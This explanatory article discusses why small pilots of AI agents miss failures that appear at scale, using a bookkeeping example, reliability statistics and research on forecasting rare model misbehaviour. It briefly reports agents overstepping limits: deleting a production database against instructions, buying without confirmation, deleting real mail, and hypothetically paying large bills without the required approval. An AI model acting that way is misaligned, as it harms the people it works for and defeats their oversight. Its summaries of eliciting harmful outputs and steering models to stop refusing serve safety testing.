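# Why small pilots of AI agents miss failures that appear at scale

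## What is a pilot of an AI agent supposed to show?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on files, accounts, services or machines. Organisations usually start with a pilot, in which a few people try the agent on short tasks with modest amounts of data, and use the results to decide whether to go further. A pilot is a good way to find out whether people like the agent and whether it saves them time, but it is much worse at revealing certain failures that matter once thousands of people rely on the agent. These failures are scale-dependent, meaning that the chance of them happening, or of anyone noticing them, depends on how many tasks the agent attempts, how long and how large those tasks are, and how many agents work at once.

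Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. A new drug typically reaches the market after trials in a few thousand people, and millions may then take it, so regulators keep gathering evidence after approval. Agents are newer, and practices for testing them are still developing.

### One task, step by step

In an invented example, the bookkeeper at one of a chain's 200 shops types an instruction to an AI agent to pay this week's supplier invoices, but to ask before paying anything over £1,000. The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that carries out what the text requests. The model first outputs a tool call, a short structured request, to search the mailbox for invoices since Monday. The program runs the search and adds the result, a list of six messages, to the text the model works on. The model's next call opens the first message, which contains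 a £240 bill from a dairy. Another call enters the payment with the bank, and the program adds the bank's confirmation to the text. Calls and results alternate like this until the fifth invoice, which is for £1,900. The agent stops and asks the bookkeeper, who approves the payment. After paying the sixth invoice, the agent reports that it has finished.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to that last message. Two runs of the same task can end differently, because language models choose their output partly by chance. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore launches six runs of every task in its tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, a 2025 model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every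 time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the two thirds with consistent results, a second run added nothing to the first, so repeating one task many times is a poor substitute for trying many different tasks.

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the invoice run, the instruction, the calls and the results all take up space in the window. Six invoices leave most of it empty. Several thousand might not fit, and then the program has to drop some of the earlier history or replace it with a summary. The bookkeeper's condition about £1,000 is at the very beginning of that history, so it could be lost.

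Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, studied millions of interactions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This includes systems that make a single call and stop, but the failures discussed here mostly require many steps.

### The decision a pilot informs

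A pilot is a limited deployment meant to inform the decision to deploy more widely. Unlike a laboratory test, it involves real invoices and real money. If the chain tries the agent in five branches for a month, the managers mainly want to predict how it would perform in all 200, so that they can decide whether to expand the deployment, change it or drop it.

Part of that prediction is easy. If the agent saves bookkeepers an hour a week, a month in five branches will probably show it, because the benefit appears in most runs. Serious harm is concentrated in a few runs, and averages hide it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and still have a fine average. They cite a Replit AI assistant that deleted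 a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases, they write, internal assessments had judged the agents capable.

Those two stories don't include a count of the uses that went well, so they don't show the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says that operators rarely record exposure, and without it a number of failures can't be converted into a rate. The paper suggests measuring exposure in miles for vehicles and in task-hours or tool calls for other systems. For agents, one can also count runs, steps or users. The choice matters because three hundred runs over small mailboxes provide a decent amount of exposure to misread invoices but none to problems that occur only in very large mailboxes.

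Business surveys of how many AI pilots "fail" generally measure whether a project earned a return or went on to wider adoption, not whether the pilot revealed the agent's faults. A pilot can therefore count as a failure because a safe agent saved no money, or as a success because everyone liked it, even though it missed a dangerous fault.

### How a deployment outgrows its pilot

The chain's bookkeepers would keep doing the same kind of work after the release, but the deployment could differ from the pilot in six ways.

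| | Pilot in 5 branches | Release to 200 branches |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 in the month | 12,000 a month |
| Longest run | a few minutes | several hours, at year's end |
| Largest input | 40 messages | 9,000 messages |
| Agents at work at once | one or two, at most five | up to 200, on the last day of the month |
| Human attention | a bookkeeper approves every payment | most payments go through unread |
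| Time in use | one month | no end date |

The number of runs is the most familiar of these. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June that Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. If each user started only one run a week, a fault that occurs once in a million runs would occur about five times a week.

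Runs are also getting longer, but their length can be measured either by how long the agent runs or by how long a human expert would need for the same task. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human expert hours, at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues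 at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Running time gives a more mixed picture. Anthropic timed "turns" in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. At the start of 2026 the median turn took about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns had changed: the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, then fell somewhat. Faster models can shorten a run even when the task stays hard. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the model, released in September 2026, needs roughly 40 minutes per task on a demanding test of computer use, while its predecessor needed about 75. An organisation that measures exposure only in hours would conclude that the newer model had done less work.

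Inputs grow after a pilot because people choose small, tidy material for the trial, but the mailbox or code base they eventually want help with is large and messy.

The number of agents working at the same time grows with the number of users, and one user can start several. Johnston and colleagues found that each week, more than 10% of Codex users at some point manage three or more agents at once.

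Meanwhile each action gets less attention. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. (Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with.) Experienced users still watch, and they interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. But they tend to step in after something has started to go wrong, where a beginner would have refused the action beforehand. The amount of work agents do also makes it harder to check each action. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An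 AI laboratory is not a typical employer, but a pilot in which somebody checks every step is a poor model of any office where people don't have time to do that.

Finally, a deployment runs longer than a pilot. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a 2026 Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions and choose when to act. A four-week trial can't show how such an agent performs in its fifth month, when its notes may be out of date and passwords may have changed.

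### Three reasons for a miss

A failure may have been possible in every run of the pilot but too rare to turn up. Suppose the bank accepts a payment but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again and pays the dairy twice. If this happens once in 2,000 runs, a pilot of 300 runs has an 86% chance of missing it, while a release with 12,000 runs a month will produce about six double payments a month. The managers did nothing wrong, but the pilot had too few runs. By a calculation known as the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 100.

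A pilot can also miss a failure because it never creates the conditions that cause it. At year's end, a bookkeeper tells the agent to go through 9,000 messages and settle whatever is outstanding, with the usual instruction to ask before paying any bill over £1,000. The history outgrows the context window, and the program replaces the early part with a summary that omits this instruction. The agent then pays a £14,000 bill without asking. Another ten months of piloting on 40-message mailboxes would not have revealed the problem, but a single trial on a full-size mailbox might have. Something similar happened with an agent that behaved well on a small test inbox and then began deleting mail from its owner's real one.

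Other failures happen only when many agents act at once. On the last afternoon of the month, 200 agents check the company's shared account within the same few seconds. Each sees a balance of £60,000 and pays a £500 bill. Together they pay £100,000, which leaves the account £40,000 overdrawn. If they had paid one after another, the later ones would have found too little money and stopped. No log of any one run contains a mistake, so testing one agent alone will not reveal this failure, however many times it runs or however large its mailbox is. A pilot in five branches will not reveal it either, because its agents can spend only £2,500 in total.

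The same condition can be rare in one pilot and absent from another, depending on how the tasks were chosen. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. If the chain sampled 300 turns at random from ordinary use, it would have about a 26% chance of catching at least one that long, so very long turns would be a rare event in that pilot. If the managers had capped every turn at ten minutes, the pilot would have included none, however many turns it ran. The distinction matters because catching a rare failure takes many more runs, while catching one caused by length or size may take only a few runs that are long or large enough.

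### When the users or the tasks change

All three of these misses can occur while the same sort of people do the same sort of work. If the people or the work change, even a large pilot can miss the failures that result. Suppose all 200 bookkeepers use the agent for a year without trouble, and the chain then gives it to its shop managers, who cannot recognise a forged invoice, or to its lawyers, who want it to negotiate disputed bills. The year's use is evidence only about bookkeepers paying bills. Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability has to state the intended users, the inputs and the tools, and that the evidence holds only while these stay materially the same. A new model or a reworded standing instruction also counts as a change, and the affected parts need testing again.

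The people who use AI agents are changing. Software developers were the first to use them heavily, and nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled early in 2026 came from software engineering. By June 2026, people in other kinds of office work made up about 20% of Codex's users, and OpenAI reported that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Code is unusually easy to check because developers can run it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work can take considerable effort and sometimes the same expertise as doing it. If programmers, who would notice broken code, report no failures, that is weak evidence that an agent can reliably draft contracts for someone who will sign them without reading them.

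## How much can a pilot without failures rule out?

Suppose the chain's pilot ends after 300 runs without a failure, and the release will involve the same kind of users and tasks. A failure rate much above one in 100 is then implausible.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that any one run fails. Each run then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs don't affect each other, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

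An agent might confuse two suppliers with similar names and pay the wrong one once in 10,000 runs. A pilot of 300 runs would have about a 3% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰) of including such a payment. A million runs would produce about 100 of them.

| Runs | Chance of at least one failure, if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Average number of failures | Highest rate still plausible after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
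| 300 | 3% | 0.03 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 | 3 in a million |

The managers don't know *p*, so they have to work out how high it could be before a pilot with no failures became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, and it gives the last column of the table. For 300 runs the ceiling is 1%, which is a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000. At 12,000 runs a month, a 1% failure rate would mean an average of 120 failures a month.

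The 3 is for 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note for medical researchers, suggests that being able to choose the level may matter in a small pilot. "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such pilots would have no failures. The confidence level is not the probability that the agent is safe.

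Surgeons learned the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a colleague. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

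The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, and treating it as an estimate is misleading. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to some side effects that appeared only after approval. This can make a side effect look more common than it is because the trials were small.

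### Runs by the same user

The derivation assumed that runs are independent, but runs by the same person rarely are. One bookkeeper's suppliers all send tidy invoices, while another's bank connection drops every afternoon. Once the agent has handled fourteen of a bookkeeper's runs, the fifteenth adds little information. Similarly, METR's repeated runs of one task mostly gave the same result.

The correlation *r* between a user's runs is 0 if their outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they all end the same way. For a rare failure, *r* = 0.3 means that if one of a user's runs fails, each of that user's other runs has roughly a 30% chance of failing too. If each user contributes *m* runs, then *n* runs in total have an effective sample size of *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), which means they carry about as much information as that many independent runs.

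Suppose the chain had recruited 20 bookkeepers for 15 runs each. With *r* = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 58 independent runs. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3/58, or about 5%.

The formula comes from the study of averages, so it is only an approximation for a pilot without failures. To check it, suppose the failure affects only users with a certain kind of mailbox. After twenty users without a failure, up to about 14% of all users could still have such a mailbox. If the agent fails in a third of those users' runs, the overall failure rate could be as high as 4.6%, close to what the formula gives. If the risk varies more smoothly from user to user, the same correlation allows an overall rate of only about 3%.

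The chain's actual pilot was worse than this, because five bookkeepers with 60 runs each provide only about 16 effective runs. Three hundred bookkeepers with one run each would provide the full 300. The managers can't estimate *r* from a record with no failures, but they could estimate it from smaller mistakes, such as misread dates, by checking whether those cluster in a few branches.

### Failures that nobody notices

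A pilot's record can also be clean because nobody noticed the failures. A duplicate payment to the dairy looks like any other payment until the dairy's statement arrives, which may be after the pilot has ended. If users notice each failure with probability *d*, the pilot can only limit the rate of noticed failures, *p* × *d*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). When users notice half of all failures, 300 independent runs with no noticed failures rule out only failure rates above 2%.

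The ceiling also depends on how missed checks are spread across bookkeepers. A bookkeeper who checks every second payment will probably catch at least one of several duplicates. But if ten of the 20 bookkeepers never check anything, their 150 runs provide no evidence, so the effective sample falls to about 29 runs and the ceiling rises to about 10%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm when a study reports "zero events", and how many patients they studied and for how long.

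### Worse harm needs more runs

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. If the agent garbles one draft email in 100, the bookkeeper loses a few minutes rewriting it, so 300 clean runs may be enough evidence. Deleting the payment database does far more harm, and the managers might accept only one deletion in ten years. At 12,000 runs a month, that is one in 1.44 million runs. By the rule of three, they would need about 4.3 million clean runs to show that the agent meets that limit, which would take 1,200 years at the pilot's pace of 300 runs a month.

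Driverless cars present the same problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than American drivers. The distance was 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, which happened 190 times per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles for reported injuries. For deaths, which happened 1.09 times per 100 million miles, it was 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover the distance for crashes in a month, but would need 12.5 years to cover the distance for deaths.

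Those distances assume that the cars never fail. If they instead killed people 20% less often than human drivers do, showing the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, and the test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' fatality rate before the public started using them.

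Aviation has even stricter targets, because fleets fly so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

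In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for reliability like that. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

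Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove this limit. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures and fixes was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so clean runs from before and after it can't simply be added together.

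Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies in a simulated office. With 10,000 copies, a million five-minute runs would take about eight hours. It is harder to make the simulated invoices as messy as real ones and to judge a million results. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes much longer than producing it.

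A pilot can show that an agent meets a moderate reliability target, and good design can make such a target sufficient. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, mention the safety system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based part had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a separate hardwired part had a target of one in 10,000. The software did not have to be nearly perfect because it was not the only protection. Similarly, a payment limit that the bank enforces would reduce how much the chain has to prove about its agent.

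### Counting earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini also give a forecast for someone who knows only that a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. If time is measured in runs, the chain's 300 runs without a failure would imply only a 2.4% chance of getting through the 12,000 runs in the first month of the release without one.

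Assessors always know something about an agent before the pilot. The vendor has tested it, and other companies may have used it for a year. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. An assessor states how likely each possible failure rate seems before the pilot (the "prior"), then updates those probabilities using the pilot's result. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, and after a pilot without failures, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities they chose.

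Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for less. The assessor states only the one or two probabilities that the evidence supports, and then uses the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence in the final claim. In an example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and needs to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. After *n* clean runs, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

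0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.9999ⁿ).

By this formula, 95% confidence takes about 20,500 clean runs, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. (Only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the rate is low enough.) An assessor who starts at 90% needs only about 8,300 runs, but one who starts at 50% needs nearly 33,000. So earlier evidence can save a lot of testing, but only if it is strong. A pilot of 300 clean runs raises the confidence from 75% to only 75.5%, so the assessor had nearly all of that confidence before the pilot.

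The chain would therefore have to defend its starting figure. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's track record could support a very high one. If all five of a vendor's earlier agents were safe enough, and nothing else is known, their formula gives the sixth a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of being safe enough too. Even that assumes the new agent is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A proposal called confidence bootstrapping uses evidence from each stage of a release to support the next.

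A clean record can also be misleading, because engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the data on that failure obsolete. The version in use therefore always has a clean record, and ordinary estimates based on it are too optimistic. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses conservative Bayesian inference for underwater robots for this reason. Estimates for an AI agent would be too optimistic in the same way if its vendor changed it after every serious incident.

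Not all statisticians think assessors should aim for pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. If the managers planned for 120 wrong payments a month when the likely number was one, they might reject a useful agent or spend too much on checks. This objection is fair when the managers want a forecast of ordinary costs. It is weaker when they are deciding whether to give the agent access to the payment database, because too much optimism there could cost them far more than too much caution. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that no prior is conservative for every purpose. The most pessimistic prior for a claim about the failure rate may not be the most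 pessimistic for a claim about next month's runs.

### When more clean runs lower confidence

The 20,500 runs in that example have to be independent. Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor has a small doubt about this, confidence rises at first as the number of runs without failures grows, but eventually falls towards zero.

To see why, suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability to an extreme kind of dependence, in which every run has the same result as the first. An agent with a failure rate of just over 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.9999 of passing the first run, and if it passed, it would also pass the next million. This could happen if every test was too easy, or if the people checking the results couldn't recognise a failure. The right-hand column below shows the results when the 5% is taken out of the pessimistic 25% and the other figures from the example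 stay the same.

| Clean runs | Confidence with no doubt about independence | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 300 | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs is very unlikely to complete a million independent runs without a failure. A test that can't detect failures would report that result almost every time, so as the number of clean runs grows, a broken test becomes a better explanation than a working test of such an agent.

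The collapse depends on the pessimistic prior, which allows for no failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Most people would take a million clean runs as a sign that the true rate was lower than that. When Salako and Zhao let the assessor believe that the software might have no faults, the confidence no longer collapsed. With a 70% prior belief in fault-free software and a 5% doubt about independence, it leveled off at about 93%. Such a prior belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it is hard to defend for an agent built on a language model.

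Even so, the doubt limits what extra runs can achieve, and removing it takes a different kind of evidence. The chain could slip a few duplicate invoices into the pilot and see whether anyone notices when the agent pays them. A real failure can also help. Salako and Zhao, analyzing driverless cars, found cases in which a long record with a few failures justified more confidence than one with none. Successes resumed after the failures, which was evidence against the extreme dependence that the assessor feared.

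## Can failures too rare for the pilot be forecast?

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, even if the agent was safe in one and lucky in another. Researchers at Anthropic measured how close a model comes to failing and used this to forecast failures too rare to appear in their tests. OpenAI took a more direct approach, replaying old conversations through new models before releasing them. Both methods have produced useful forecasts for chatbots, but there is less evidence that they work for agents.

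### Measuring near misses

Suppose the managers worry that a forged email could persuade the agent to change a supplier's bank details. They give the agent the same email 1,000 times, and it makes the change ten times. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces a particular unwanted behaviour when it answers that input once. For this email, it is about 1%. If the managers had tried the email only once, they would probably have thought it harmless.

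In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use elicitation probabilities from a test to forecast how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of inputs grows. They convert each input's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads the probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. For each of the ten highest scores in the test, they calculate the fraction of inputs that scored at least that high. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction against the score, and extend the line to fractions too small to observe in the test.

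For example, suppose the managers test 1,000 emails. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10%, the tenth-riskiest has a probability of 1%, and the eight in between fall exactly on the line. Real scores scatter, which is why the method uses ten of them. The line is ln(fraction) = −3.32 × score − 9.68, so the highest score among *n* emails should be about (ln *n* − 9.68) / 3.32.

| | How rare | Elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Score |
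|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-highest in the test | 1 in 100 | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| Highest in the test | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| Forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 32% | 1.15 | −0.14 |
| Forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 56% | 0.58 | 0.55 |

If the managers had tried each email once, and only those ten were at all risky, they would have had a 72% chance of seeing no failure. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 emails will include about one that fools the agent more than half the time, and a fraudster who found that email could send it to every branch.

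The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the far end of the distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the fraction falls in a nearly straight line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They covered 19 substances and had a model write 100,000 requests for each. Sampling thousands of answers to every request would have taken too much computation, so in most tests they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer from the tested model's token probabilities. This misses harmful answers that are worded differently, but it let them check forecasts against tens of thousands of inputs.

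Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a wider set of tests, some starting from only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores (a "log-normal" fit), was too low 72% of the time, probably because the many ordinary requests largely determine the curve's shape. The better method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of its misses must have been very large.

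A smaller experiment came closer to how people use a model. The researchers sampled 100 answers, and sometimes 500, to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether any contained useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although choosing an answer is very different from taking an action.

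For an agent, every sample is a complete run, so taking 1,000 samples for each of 1,000 emails would require a million runs. Because only the ten highest scores matter, Jones and colleagues suggest that testers can reduce the number of runs by no longer sampling an input once its score is clearly not among them.

All of these forecasts assume that the test inputs and the inputs after release come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this in the experiments by drawing both from the same pool. In practice, attackers change their approach when it fails, and users find new things to do with a model.

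### When the forecast is too low

The forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method's forecasts normally tend to be too high, which is the safer direction. The calculation treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but that score is typically somewhat rarer, so the line climbs too fast. The bias can reverse when the test happens to miss a rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

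Suppose one email in 10,000 comes from a real supplier's hacked account, and these emails fool the agent almost every time. A test of 1,000 emails has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the line describes only ordinary forgeries, but a release that handles 100,000 emails will receive about ten from hacked accounts.

Something like this seems to happen with real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of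 the time, perhaps because one model wrote all their test requests for each substance from a single instruction. Those requests were probably much more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting formula can't fully solve this. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no formula that uses only the common ones will work. They instead trained the model so that its worst scores would lie closer to the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But such training can also make a model predictable by making it worse. When they left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

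A high forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a release. A low forecast is reassuring only if managers have grounds to think their test included every kind of input that matters, and a small pilot rarely gives them any.

### Making a rare failure common

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for each input, and small probabilities are slow to measure by ordinary sampling. If an input causes a failure once in 10,000 answers, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 500 answers will contain no failures.

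Importance sampling avoids this problem by sampling from an altered model that fails much more often. It weights each failure by the original model's probability of giving that answer, divided by the altered model's. If the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.2, each occurrence in the sample counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. If 100 of 500 sampled answers are this harmful one, they add up to 0.05 of a failure, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

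In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered models by adjusting the original model's internal activations so that it was less likely to refuse. Their method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Wording also mattered. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, none of which was a deliberate attempt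 to trick the model. So if the managers find that one forged email is harmless, they have learned little about how the agent would respond to the same request in slightly different words.

The chain probably couldn't use this method itself, because it requires access to the model's weights, which most vendors of leading models keep private. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies. Long runs are harder because the correction multiplies together one ratio per token. If the altered model is 1% more likely than the original to produce each token, the ratios multiply to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few runs with very large correction factors can then dominate the estimate.

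Later methods can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events, though mostly in small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights to make the event more common, then correct the estimate for that change, checking that the correction stays stable. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, and for the rarest events in their simplest setting they needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling. Their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes a huge number of samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses 8 million outputs, including some that should occur only once in a hundred trillion. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has verified that paper's estimates for the rarest outputs.

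In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measure how often various blends comply and extrapolate to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to find out which requests the model would ever comply with. They say the method could also work on whole multi-step tests, but they observed the trend they extrapolate in one small model, and it may not hold elsewhere.

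A customer who can only send prompts and read replies has fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that works toward rare events in stages. Each stage keeps the most extreme results and generates variations on the prompts that produced them. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, three stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The researchers tried the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

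These methods also make different kinds of mistake. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several of them on very small models. Some never found the rarest events and put their probability at zero, while others gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be. For the payment database, the managers should prefer a method that overestimates, because an estimate of zero could lead them to remove a safeguard.

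### Replaying old conversations

All of those methods require testers to know which failure they are looking for, but deployment simulation can also find failures that nobody has thought of. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and lying about what a tool returned. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release, when the researchers can check it by grading real conversations the same way.

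OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with details that could identify users removed. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13.

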